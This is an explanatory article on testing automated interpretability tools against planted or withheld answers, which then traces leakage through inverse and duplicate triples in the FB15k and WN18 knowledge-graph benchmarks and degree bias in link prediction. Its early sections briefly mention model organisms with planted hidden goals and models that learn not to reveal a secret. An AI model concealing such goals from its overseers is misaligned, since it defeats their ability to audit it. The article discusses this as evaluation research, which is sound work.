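# Testing automated interpretability tools against planted and withheld answers

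## Testing a discovery tool against an answer it has not seen

Automated interpretability uses software to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose the network's design and training data, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Interpretability researchers try to recover it. Until recently they did this mostly by hand, one behaviour at a time. Now programs do much of the searching, and some are language models that plan and run their own experiments.

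When a discovery tool reports a mechanism inside a network that no one understands, testers have no known answer to check it against. They can instead choose a case where they know the answer and keep it from the tool. That answer is the *withheld ground truth*, and testers score the tool by how much of it the tool recovers. Knowledge-graph researchers have tested discovery methods this way since at least 2013. A knowledge graph is a database of facts about people, places and things, nearly always with gaps, and researchers hide some of the known facts to see whether a program can fill them back in. The programs scored well, but on the standard tests trivial rules scored nearly as well. Interpretability tests are newer and cover a different subject, but in them too a tool can reach the withheld answer by a method that has little to do with discovery.

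### What the tools produce

Some tools return a *circuit*, the subset of a network's components and connections that the tool identifies as carrying out a particular behaviour. For example, a language model may continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a behaviour researchers call indirect object identification. Current language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each word. A circuit for this behaviour would be the few heads and blocks that pick out the right name.

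*Circuit discovery*, the automated search for such a circuit, usually relies on *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt, swaps the output of a single component for the value it had on a different prompt, and lets the rest of the run continue. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect as a subtraction:

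effect of a component = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M measures the behaviour, for instance by how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John". A program called ACDC applies the same idea to connections. It works backwards from the network's output, patches each connection in turn, deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold, and returns the connections that remain. *Ablation* is the general name for replacing a component's output to see what changes. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on another input.

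Other tools return *features*. A feature is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as being Python code. Single neurons make poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that learns a set of features and rewrites activations as combinations of a few of them. These features come without names, so in the usual pipeline, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description. A second model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. A high score shows that the description predicts when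 the feature is active, but not that the network uses the feature.

The output can also be a plain-language account of what one component does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, that explains the parts of a known circuit. In each round, the model reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. The system is an *investigator agent*, a language model that uses supplied tools to run experiments on another model and reports what it finds. Other investigator agents search more broadly for a hidden behaviour, such as a secret goal, and produce a claim about how the model under study will act in situations that nobody has tried yet.

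### Why nobody can check the output directly

A standard check for circuits is *faithfulness*, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. If 18 heads alone still produce "Mary", they are evidently enough for the task. The check is useful, but it cannot replace an answer key. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had found in language models. They scored each circuit for faithfulness and then measured, on fresh prompts, how often it gave the full model's answer (on one task, how often it gave an acceptable one). In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the fresh prompts.

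Part of the problem is that ablating the components outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it copes with these artificial inputs. The results depend heavily on the kind of replacement values used. On a task about comparing years, with circuits that the experimenters had made by editing a published one, the rate of wrong preferences was 4.4% when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. However, the yardstick on fresh prompts also involves ablation, so the experiment shows that two reasonable scores disagree but doesn't establish which circuit the model actually uses.

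A better score might not identify the correct explanation either, because several explanations can pass the same test perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For any one of those circuits, several incompatible interpretations of what the neurons computed fitted equally well. The group also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. Both passed the strictest causal test in use, each in more than one place in the network.

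Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the level of detail, so their explanations really do conflict, rather than differing only because one is coarser than another, as a street map differs from a subway map. They still take seriously the view that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, whether or not it is unique. In a large model, nobody can list all the candidates, and a tool returns one of them without showing how many others would have passed. Small changes in the question can change which one it returns. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points to evidence that discovered circuits change markedly when the experimenter paraphrases the prompts.

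Careful human work has the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, which are algebraic operations such as combining rotations. One team published an account of the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues leave open whether a mechanistic explanation has an objective ground truth.

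An experiment from neuroscience shows why it helps to know the answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Working in simulation, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of a smaller group stopped only one game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, that some games need and others do not, but the results alone could lead a researcher to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording could call that conclusion "grossly misleading" because engineers understand the chip at every level. If the same result had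 come from a brain or a naturally trained network, researchers might well have accepted the conclusion.

### Where an answer key comes from

Testers can take an answer key from facts already on record, earlier human research, or a structure they build themselves. Who they have to keep the key from depends on which source they use.

Knowledge-graph tests use facts already recorded in the graph as the answer key. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a *triple* of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ludvig van Beethoven, profession, Composer). In *link prediction*, testers remove some triples, train a model on the rest, and then give it each removed triple with the head or tail missing. The model scores and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing one. Most of these models are embedding models, which represent entities and relations as lists of numbers. TransE,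 an early and simple one, learns these numbers so that adding the relation's list to the head's gives a result close to the tail's.

Two measures summarise the ranks. *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. *Hits@k* is the share of queries for which the correct answer is among the top k. Suppose a model faces three queries about Beethoven:

| Query | Withheld answer | Rank | 1 / rank |
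|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, profession, ? | Composer | 1 | 1.00 |
| Beethoven, place of birth, ? | Bonn | 4 | 0.25 |
| Beethoven, place of death, ? | Vienna | 10 | 0.10 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. Hits@1 is 33% and Hits@10 is 100%, so the same model looks weak or perfect depending on the measure. Mean reciprocal rank responds mostly to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving Bonn from fourth to second would raise it to 0.53, while moving Vienna from tenth to fifth would raise it only to 0.48.

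Some queries have more than one right answer. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tim Burton, who directed both *Edward Scissorhands* and *Alice in Wonderland*. If the testers removed only *Edward Scissorhands*, a model should not be penalized for ranking the other film higher. To compute "filtered" scores, testers therefore drop the other known right answers from the list before counting. In one standard benchmark, which has 14,951 entities, random ranking would put the right answer in the top ten about once in 1,500 queries. A Hits@10 of 50% is therefore far above chance, but it does not necessarily show discovery.

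The model must not see the removed triples during training, nor the same facts in other forms, such as a link written backwards. Whoever tunes the model should not see them either. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, observe that an outside party holds the test data in prediction contests, whereas most researchers who use machine learning in science have the whole dataset while they build their models.

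Earlier human findings can also serve as an answer key. Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses and measured how well their agent's explanations matched the human ones. One of the analyses covers the 18 heads that perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Free-text explanations can't be scored by rank, so they used *grading by a language model*. GPT-5 received the agent's description of a component along with all the human descriptions for that circuit, and picked the human description that fitted best. This score depends on the number of descriptions to choose from. One of the six circuits has only two, so a random guess would be right half the time.

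The answer key must stay out of the agent's training data, which is hard to ensure for famous results. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite at least one of the published circuits from memory. The grader has to see the key, but it should not know the circuit beforehand, because it could then read the published answer into a vague description. GPT-5 showed signs of knowing the same circuit. Human findings can also be incomplete or wrong, so an agent can lose marks for a correct answer.

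*Planted ground truth* avoids that last problem, because the testers build or train the answer into a model. One way is to write a short program and compile it into the weights of a transformer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes part of its answer key from such programs. The testers know a compiled transformer's structure exactly, but it may look little like anything that ordinary training produces. Another way is to train a *model organism*, a model that developers deliberately give a known unusual property so that they can test methods on it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that laboratories study in place of others, and Jonas and Kording used it for their chip. A model organism is closer to a real model than a compiled transformer is, but its makers know less precisely what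 it learned.

When an answer is planted, neither the tool nor the person operating it must see the key, because a person who knows the answer will tend to steer towards it. Once a benchmark is published, later language models may be trained on it, so its answers can no longer be assumed secret. The answer also can't be hidden from the model that contains it. If a tester can get the answer by asking that model, a high score is little evidence that reading its activations helped. *Pando*, a 2026 benchmark whose planted answers are decision trees (fixed sequences of simple tests), calls this the "elicitation confounder" and was designed to address it. Planted tests also need a *control model*, prepared in the same way but with nothing planted. Any secret that a tool reports in a control model is a false discovery.

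### When a right answer is not a discovery

A *shortcut* is a way to produce the withheld answer without the kind of discovery that the test is meant to measure. It gives the right answer on the test but would not work on an unknown model. For example, an agent might name the correct attention heads because it has read the paper about them, but no such paper exists for a model that came out last week.

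The definition borrows from two older ideas. One is leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as a spurious relationship in the data that will be absent from the cases the scientific claim is about. Their clearest example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The predictions were accurate but no help with new patients who had not yet been diagnosed. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

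The other is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that a network learns, but in a test of an interpretability tool the shortcut may lie anywhere in the procedure, from the agent's memory to how the testers planted the answer.

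A toy example from the same paper shows how shortcuts differ from plain error and from overfitting. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. A rule that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is plain error, because it fails even on the training pictures, where moons have white pixels too. A network that memorised each training picture would be overfitting, and would do well on those pictures but poorly on new ones from the same source. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained learned which corners the shapes appeared in, so it did well on new pictures of the same kind and dropped to chance accuracy only when the shapes moved to new positions.

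So testing on held-back examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, catches overfitting but not shortcuts. Akrami and colleagues describe the problem with knowledge-graph tests as both leakage and "a form of overfitting", but the models did well on triples they had never seen, so they had not overfitted in the narrower sense. A bug in the scoring program, or a grader that accepts a wrong description, is plain error because it makes the score itself false.

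Whether a route counts as a shortcut depends on the claim the score has to support. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that judging which inputs to a prediction are legitimate takes knowledge of the problem and cannot be done from a general list. If the only goal is to find a model's secret, asking the model is a good method. Asking becomes a shortcut when the testers want to know whether a tool that reads activations adds anything, or how well the tool would work on a model that has learned not to reveal its secret.

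Testers can measure how much a suspected shortcut could contribute to a tool's score by running a *shortcut baseline*, a simple method that uses only the shortcut. For the rats, this would have been a test of smell in the dark. If the baseline scores nearly as high as the tool, the tool's score is not evidence of discovery, even if the tool did not use the shortcut.

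## Inverse links in the FB15k and WN18 knowledge graphs

From 2013 on, researchers compared link-prediction methods mostly on two benchmarks, FB15k and WN18. Both come from the paper that introduced TransE, *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013). FB15k is a sample of Freebase, a large public database of general facts. To keep the sample small, Bordes and colleagues included only entities that appeared in Wikilinks, a database tied to Wikipedia, and required both entities and relations to have at least 100 mentions in Freebase. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English whose entities are word senses and whose relations link, for instance, a general term to a more specific one.

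| | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 1,345 | 18 |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 141,442 |
| Validation triples (for tuning) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 5,000 |

Bordes and colleagues assigned triples to the training, validation and test sets at random. TransE then put the right answer in its top ten for 47.1% of the FB15k queries and 89.2% of the WN18 queries. Random assignment normally keeps test answers out of the training data, but it fails here because many facts in these graphs come in pairs, with one half in the test set and the other in the training set.

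### How a reversed triple gives away the answer

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, give the example of cats and felines. WordNet records the connection twice, as (cat, hypernym, feline), which gives a more general term for a cat, and as (feline, hyponym, cat), which gives a more specific term for a feline. Suppose the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, so the query is (feline, hyponym, ?). A program that treats "hyponym" as the reverse of "hypernym" can search the training set for (?, hypernym, feline) and find "cat". It might also find "lion", but that is also a correct answer, and filtered scoring removes it from the list if the dataset records it. The program therefore ranks "cat" first without using any other information about cats.

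Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form seven inverse pairs. Three more are symmetric, meaning that they hold in both directions, as with (begin, verb_group, start) and (start, verb_group, begin). Freebase automatically stored each new fact as two triples, such as (A Room With A View, directed_by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, film, A Room With A View), and used a special relation to record which relations were reverses of each other. Bordes and colleagues knew of one form of the problem and removed relations whose names began with an exclamation mark, which swapped the head and tail of another relation. Pairs in which both relations had ordinary names remained.

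The random split put about 82% of FB15k's triples into training, so if a test triple's reverse was in the dataset, there was roughly an 82% chance that it was in training and leaked the answer. To count these cases exactly, researchers needed the list of reverse relations from the version of Freebase used to build FB15k, but the benchmark's creators could not remember its date. Akrami and colleagues compared old snapshots and chose one from May 5, 2013, which contains 99.54% of FB15k's triples. By that snapshot's list, 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples (70.3%) had their reverse in training. In WN18, 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples (93.2%) did. This is close to the most that a random split could produce, since about 93.4% of WN18's triples went into training.

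Dettmers and colleagues give a higher figure for FB15k, 81%, and describe it as leakage through inverse relations. The figure comes from a broader count by Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*. They included every test triple whose two entities were already directly linked in training, through any relation and in either direction. For example, if the training set contains the fact that someone lives in Paris, a test triple that says the same person works in Paris counts, although neither fact is the reverse of the other. They found 80.9% for FB15k and 94.0% for WN18. So about a tenth of FB15k's test triples have a direct link in training that is not a listed reverse. In WN18 the two counts nearly agree, because WN18 contains few direct links other than reverses.

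### What a rule can score without embeddings

Dettmers and colleagues built a shortcut baseline that uses inverse relations and nothing else. It works in three steps:

1. For every pair of relations r₁ and r₂, count how often a training triple (s, r₁, o) comes with a matching triple (o, r₂, s).
2. Treat the two relations as inverses if the share of triples with a match reaches a threshold, which is 0.99 minus the fraction of the whole dataset that went into validation and testing. The subtraction allows for matching triples that the split has moved out of training. The threshold comes to about 0.81 for FB15k and 0.92 for WN18.
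3. For each test triple, look for inverse matches outside the test set. If there are k matches, give the right answer a random place among the top k. If there are none, give it a random rank.

After a bug fix, the rule's Hits@1 was 65.8% on FB15k and 95.3% on WN18. ConvE, the embedding model that the same paper introduced, scored 55.8% and 93.5%. On FB15k, however, ConvE's Hits@10 was 83.1%, while the rule's was only 66.0%. When the rule finds a match, it usually ranks the answer first, and otherwise it guesses, so counting the top ten adds almost nothing to its score. An embedding model can also rank an answer fourth or seventh on partial evidence. The leak therefore accounts for much of the embedding models' performance on FB15k, but not all of it.

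Akrami and colleagues wrote a similar rule, which pairs relations whose entity pairs overlap by more than 80%. It reached a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best embedding models they tested scored 73.8% on FB15k (RotatE) and 94.6% on WN18 (TuckER). On FB15k, the rule did slightly better than a lookup in Freebase's list of reverses, which would have scored 70.3%, presumably because the rule also catches closely matching relations that Freebase doesn't list as reverses.

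A simple rule can match a model's score even if the model hasn't learned that rule. Akrami and colleagues therefore split FB15k's test triples by whether a reversed or duplicate version existed elsewhere in the data. ConvE ranked the right answer first for 64.3% of triples with such a version and 37.3% of those without one. They also examined the test triples on which five newer models outperformed TransE. By Hits@1, 91% to 95% of these had a reversed or duplicate version in the training data. Their counts imply that at most 78% of all test triples do, so the newer models' gains were concentrated on these triples. By mean rank, the range was only 79% to 82%, little more than would be expected if the gains were spread evenly.

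Leaked triples may also affect what a model learns from the rest of the graph. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) compared 16 embedding models and measured, for each test triple, how well the chains of training facts between its two entities matched the usual chains for that relation. For example, the facts that a person was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in the United States form a chain that supports American nationality. On FB15k and WN18, this measure tracked the models' accuracy more closely when it left out chains of three facts. On three benchmarks with fewer inverse links, including those longer chains helped predict which answers the models got right. The paper's explanation is that models trained on data full of reversed triples tend to rely on short connections and neglect longer ones.

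The models learned from the data which relations were inverses, without being told, and this arguably counts as discovery. In WN18, though, it amounts to ten regularities (seven inverse pairs and three symmetric relations), which together reveal 4,658 test answers. As Akrami and colleagues point out, these regularities would also be of no use for filling gaps in Freebase, because Freebase added a triple and its reverse at the same time, so one would hardly ever be missing when the other was present.

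### Duplicate and Cartesian product relations

FB15k also repeats facts in the same direction. Many Freebase facts involve more than two things, such as a football player, his team and his position. Freebase connected these through a *mediator node*, an unnamed entry that stood for the whole fact. It also stored direct edges that skipped the mediator node by joining two relations into one. FB15k left out the mediator nodes and kept the joined edges, which make up about two-thirds of its triples.

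Joined edges produced many *duplicate relations*, which have different names but connect nearly the same pairs of entities. One relation in FB15k links a football position to the players who have filled it over their careers. Another, joined through team rosters, links a position to the players who fill it for some team. Most players keep one position throughout their careers, so 87% of the pairs in the career relation also occur in the roster relation, and 97% of the roster pairs occur in the career relation. Akrami and colleagues counted two relations as duplicates if each shared more than 80% of its entity pairs with the other. They found 84 such pairs of relations, of which 80 included at least one joined relation. Another 67 pairs of relations were duplicates when one relation was reversed.

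A *Cartesian product relation* holds between every head and every tail it could apply to. For example, FB15k's "climate" relation links places to months, and every place has a climate in every month. To find such relations, Akrami and colleagues divided each relation's number of triples by its number of heads times its number of tails, and selected the relations with a ratio above 0.8. With 10 cities and 12 months, 120 triples are possible, so the relation would qualify if the data held more than 96 of them. Akrami and colleagues identified 142 such relations among FB15k's 1,345.

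Questions about these relations are easy. To answer (Tokyo, climate, ?), a model needs to learn only that the answer is a month. There are 12 months, and filtered scoring removes the ones already on record for Tokyo, so few other candidates remain. Predicting the month is also of little use. Freebase's mediator node connected Tokyo and January to an average low of 34 degrees Fahrenheit, and a useful prediction would be the temperature.

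ConvE's results on FB15k show how much easier all these relations are than the rest:

| Kind of relation | Relations in the test set | ConvE's mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 798 | 0.720 |
| Duplicate or reverse duplicate | 118 | 0.948 |
| Cartesian product | 78 | 0.881 |
| All others | 106 | 0.444 |

Cartesian product relations contribute less to the overall score than their number suggests, because they account for only 13,038 of FB15k's 592,213 triples. A rule that predicts every possible pair beats an embedding model on some of these relations but not all. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.80 against 0.42 for TransE on a relation between video games and their modes of play, but 0.83 against 0.90 on a climate relation.

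### Removing the leak changed the order of the methods

Toutanova and Chen built a version of FB15k without the leak, now called FB15k-237. They kept the 401 most frequent relations and compared each relation's entity pairs with those of every other relation, in both original and reversed order. Where at least 97% of the pairs matched, they kept only one of the relations, which left 237. They then deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training set.

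In the version by Akrami and colleagues, the inverse rule's Hits@1 fell to 1.1% on the new benchmark, FB15k-237. The strongest embedding models lost more than half of their scores, with TuckER's mean reciprocal rank falling from 0.790 to 0.355 and ConvE's from 0.698 to 0.305. TransE lost only about a quarter, falling from 0.391 to 0.288. These uneven losses changed how some models ranked against each other. ComplEx, which represents entities and relations with complex numbers, had a higher Hits@10 than TransE on FB15k (83.2% to 62.4%) but a lower one on FB15k-237 (42.3% to 47.5%).

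That comparison mixes two programs. The 83.2% comes from code by ComplEx's own developers, while Akrami and colleagues obtained the 42.3% with a different code library. The library's own result for ComplEx on FB15k was 72.7%, so the order still reverses when the code stays the same, but from a smaller lead. In the experiments of *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, which used a newer version of ComplEx, the order did not reverse at all:

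| Hits@10 | Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrami and colleagues, same code library | TransE | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| | ComplEx | 72.7% | 42.3% |
| *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* | TransE | 84.7% | 49.7% |
| | ComplEx | 90.5% | 53.0% |

By mean reciprocal rank, however, seven other models in those later experiments scored higher than TransE on FB15k but lower on FB15k-237. Five of them, including ConvE, were only slightly behind on FB15k-237, scoring between 0.280 and 0.305 against TransE's 0.310. ANALOGY and SimplE, which belong to the same family as ComplEx, were much further behind. Both scored 0.726 on FB15k, where TransE scored 0.628, but only 0.202 and 0.179 on FB15k-237. The experimenters had to choose some settings by hand, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop.

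Training strongly affects all these comparisons. TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k rose from 47.1% in the original paper to 84.7% seven years later, with the same basic formula. In *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) re-implemented 21 models and concluded that performance depends on the combination of a model's design, its training method and its treatment of inverse relations. Several designs could approach the best results if carefully configured. The leak distorted rankings, but FB15k-237 does not provide a definitive ranking to replace them.

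### What the repaired benchmarks still contain

FB15k-237 has its own problems, partly because its makers removed so much. A person's places of birth and death often coincide, but they are different facts, and someone might want to predict one from the other. Toutanova and Chen acknowledged that such direct links could legitimately exist but deleted the triples anyway, to be safe. As a result, no model is trained on the reverse of a symmetric test triple, and *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* found that every model did very badly on symmetric relations there. The deletion also creates a new regularity, because an entity directly linked to the query entity in training is never the withheld answer. A program could exploit this by ranking all such entities lower.

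Cartesian product relations also remain in FB15k-237. ConvE's mean reciprocal rank there is 0.98 for the climate relation and a perfect 1 for a relation between Olympic Games and the kinds of medal awarded. These relations are small (60 and 16 triples), so they matter more for per-relation results than for the total.

WN18RR, which Dettmers and colleagues made from WN18, has a larger leak. They kept one relation from each inverse pair, which reduced 18 relations to 11, but they also kept the three symmetric relations. So 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples, about a third, still have their reverse in the training set, and the inverse rule scores a Hits@1 of about 35%.

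The symmetric relations also put TransE at a special disadvantage. Because TransE adds a relation's numbers r to the head's to reach the tail's, a relation that holds both ways between entities a and b requires

a + r ≈ b and b + r ≈ a,

which is possible only if r is close to zero and a and b are almost the same. It can then tell that two words are close but has trouble ranking the right one first. On WN18RR its Hits@1 was 2.8% and its Hits@10 was 49.5% in the 16-model comparison. Newer models can represent symmetric relations without this trouble, and they keep a wider lead over TransE on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. Akrami and colleagues suggest that the remaining reversed triples may be the reason. On the three symmetric relations, their simple rule had a Hits@1 of 97.85%.

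The test set of WN18RR also includes 212 entities that never occur in training. They appear in about 6.7% of the test triples, which an embedding model has no basis for predicting. None of these triples has its reverse in training, since both entities would then have occurred there. Excluding them and the roughly one third of test triples that are very easy to predict from their reverses leaves about 60% to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

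YAGO3-10 passed the inverse check but failed for a different reason. It is a sample of YAGO3, a knowledge graph drawn largely from Wikipedia, and has 123,182 entities and 37 relations. Dettmers and colleagues found that their inverse rule scored a Hits@1 of only 1% on YAGO3-10, and they recommended the dataset for future research alongside FB15k-237 and WN18RR. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* also took the rule's low score as a sign that YAGO3-10 lacked the leakage in FB15k and WN18.

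Akrami and colleagues then found that two relations, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, supply about 65% of the training triples and mostly link the same athletes to the same teams. Of the isAffiliatedTo pairs, 75% also occur in playsFor, and 87% of the playsFor pairs occur in isAffiliatedTo. More than half of the test triples, 2,561 of 5,000, had a duplicate in training. Their simple rule reached a Hits@1 of 51.6%, compared with 46.2% for the best embedding model. When they removed playsFor and the redundant symmetric triples, ConvE's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.542 to 0.204.

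The inverse rule could not have detected the overlap between these two relations, because it compares each relation with the reverse of others and these two run in the same direction. Even a version that compared relations as written would have missed it. YAGO3-10's validation and test sets are so small that the rule's threshold is 0.98, well above the overlap. A low score for a shortcut baseline therefore rules out only the shortcut that the baseline uses, and only in a form it can detect.

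Predicting playsFor from isAffiliatedTo may not always be a shortcut. Athletes can have ties to clubs they do not play for, and a real graph might record the affiliation first, in which case the prediction would fill a real gap. But when this one inference decides half of a benchmark's answers, the overall score is a poor measure of performance on the other 35 relations.

### Why researchers kept using FB15k and WN18

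Toutanova and Chen published their warning in 2015. Dettmers and colleagues listed four papers from 2016 that still used the old benchmarks without addressing it, and suggested this was because the warning had not included an investigation of how severe the problem was.

Toutanova and Chen reported the share of test triples whose two entities were also directly linked in the training set, and they tested a model whose only inputs were those links. Its mean reciprocal rank on FB15k was 0.78, against 0.56 for their best embedding model under the same conditions. On WN18 it scored 0.94, and the best earlier result was 0.89. However, they did not count reversed triples separately or show how well a single fixed rule could score. Their link-only model learned a weight for each combination of relations, so readers could mistake it for a competing method and overlook what its success implied about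 the benchmark. Toutanova and Chen called the redundancy "arguably unrealistic", but they also found it surprising that embedding models did not match the link-only model, and hoped this would motivate improvements to them. On FB15k, pursuing those improvements would have meant training models to exploit the leak better.

Researchers kept using FB15k and WN18 after Dettmers and colleagues had measured the leak, so a lack of measurements can't be the reason. *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity Neighbors and Deep Memory Network* (2018) describes the leak plainly but reports results on both datasets alongside the repaired versions. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues complained that researchers were treating FB15k-237 and WN18RR as merely harder tests, and argued that nobody should use the originals any more. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*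 (2022) still listed both originals among its five datasets, with a note on the inverse triples in each. Researchers most likely still report results on the originals because readers need those scores to compare a new method with earlier ones, and each new score gives later researchers another reason to report their own.

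## Popular entities, easy wrong answers and tied scores in link prediction

Deleting reversed and duplicate triples removes one way to find the withheld answers, but a method can still score well without predicting much. It may favour entities that have many links, or the wrong answers in the test may be easy to rule out. Scoring mistakes can also inflate a result. Most of these problems come from the testing procedure rather than from particular facts, so they remain in a new dataset unless the testers also change the procedure.

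### Popular entities

In most graphs, a few entities have very many links and the rest have few. An entity's *degree* is its number of links. Outside knowledge graphs, researchers often test link prediction on graphs with one kind of link, using a simpler task than ranking. They withhold some links, draw an equal number of unlinked pairs at random, and have a method score every pair. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a withheld link scores higher than an unlinked pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

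Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, showed that this procedure favours popular entities. An entity with 100 links appears 100 times in the list of links, so it is 100 times as likely to turn up in a randomly drawn link as an entity with one. In the unlinked pairs, both are equally likely to turn up. If p(k) is the share of entities with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, then degrees in the two groups follow

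withheld links: k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩  unlinked pairs: p(k)

A high degree therefore suggests that a pair is a real link, whatever the two entities are. Aiyappa and colleagues tested a shortcut baseline that scores each pair by multiplying the two entities' degrees. Its average AUC across 90 graphs was 0.83, which placed it 13th of 26 methods, several of them neural networks. They also derived the baseline's expected AUC when degrees follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation for real graphs. Their formula simplifies to Φ(σ), where σ measures how unequal the degrees are and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an AUC of 0.69 at σ = 0.5, 0.84 at σ = 1 and 0.98 at σ = 2.

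They fix this by drawing the entities in the unlinked pairs from the same list of links, so that popular entities are equally common in both groups. The baseline's AUC then fell to 0.54, the lowest of the 26 methods. The graph neural network GCN rose from 14th to 2nd, while another, GIN, fell from 9th to 20th. The new ranking also better matched how well the methods recommended links when choosing from the whole graph.

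Degree can be informative, since a protein with many known partners may have more undiscovered ones. It can also reflect how much scientists have studied that protein. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, separated these two effects using Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph. They took one type of link at a time and shuffled the graph by repeatedly picking two links, a–b and c–d, and replacing them with a–d and c–b. This preserves every entity's degree but changes which entities are linked. The share of shuffled graphs that contain a given link is its *edge prior*, an estimate of the link's probability based on degree alone.

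Zietz and colleagues computed the prior from 70% of each network's links and used it to predict the rest. Its AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 20 networks. They then computed it from protein interactions reported in the literature and used it to predict interactions found by systematic screening. The AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Well-studied proteins have more recorded partners in the literature, but in systematic screens a gene's degree is only weakly related to how many papers mention it. A method can therefore score well on the literature network by learning which proteins are studied most.

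The shuffled graphs also provide a baseline for any other method. If a method scores as well on shuffled graphs as on the real one, its score comes from degree. Zietz and colleagues tried five standard scoring formulas on a protein network, and all but the product of degrees did better on the real graph than on the shuffled ones.

Degree alone is much less useful when a method has to rank every entity in a knowledge graph. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, ranked candidates by degree on FB15k-237 and got a Hits@10 of 6.0%, compared with 66.6% for the best trained model. An answer that scores higher than 83% of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 still ranks behind about 2,500 others.

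Popularity affects full rankings in another way. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* points out that a few entities appear in a large share of test facts, so a model can score well by handling those and neglecting the others. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) compared the embedding model RotatE with RNNLogic, which learns logical rules. RotatE did better in most popularity groups, but RNNLogic had the higher overall mean reciprocal rank. Moon and colleagues propose giving more weight to queries with unpopular answers and to relations that are rare for the entity in the query. For example, Barack Obama appears in many triples but seldom as a member of a sports team, so a question about his team should count as unpopular.

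### Easy wrong answers

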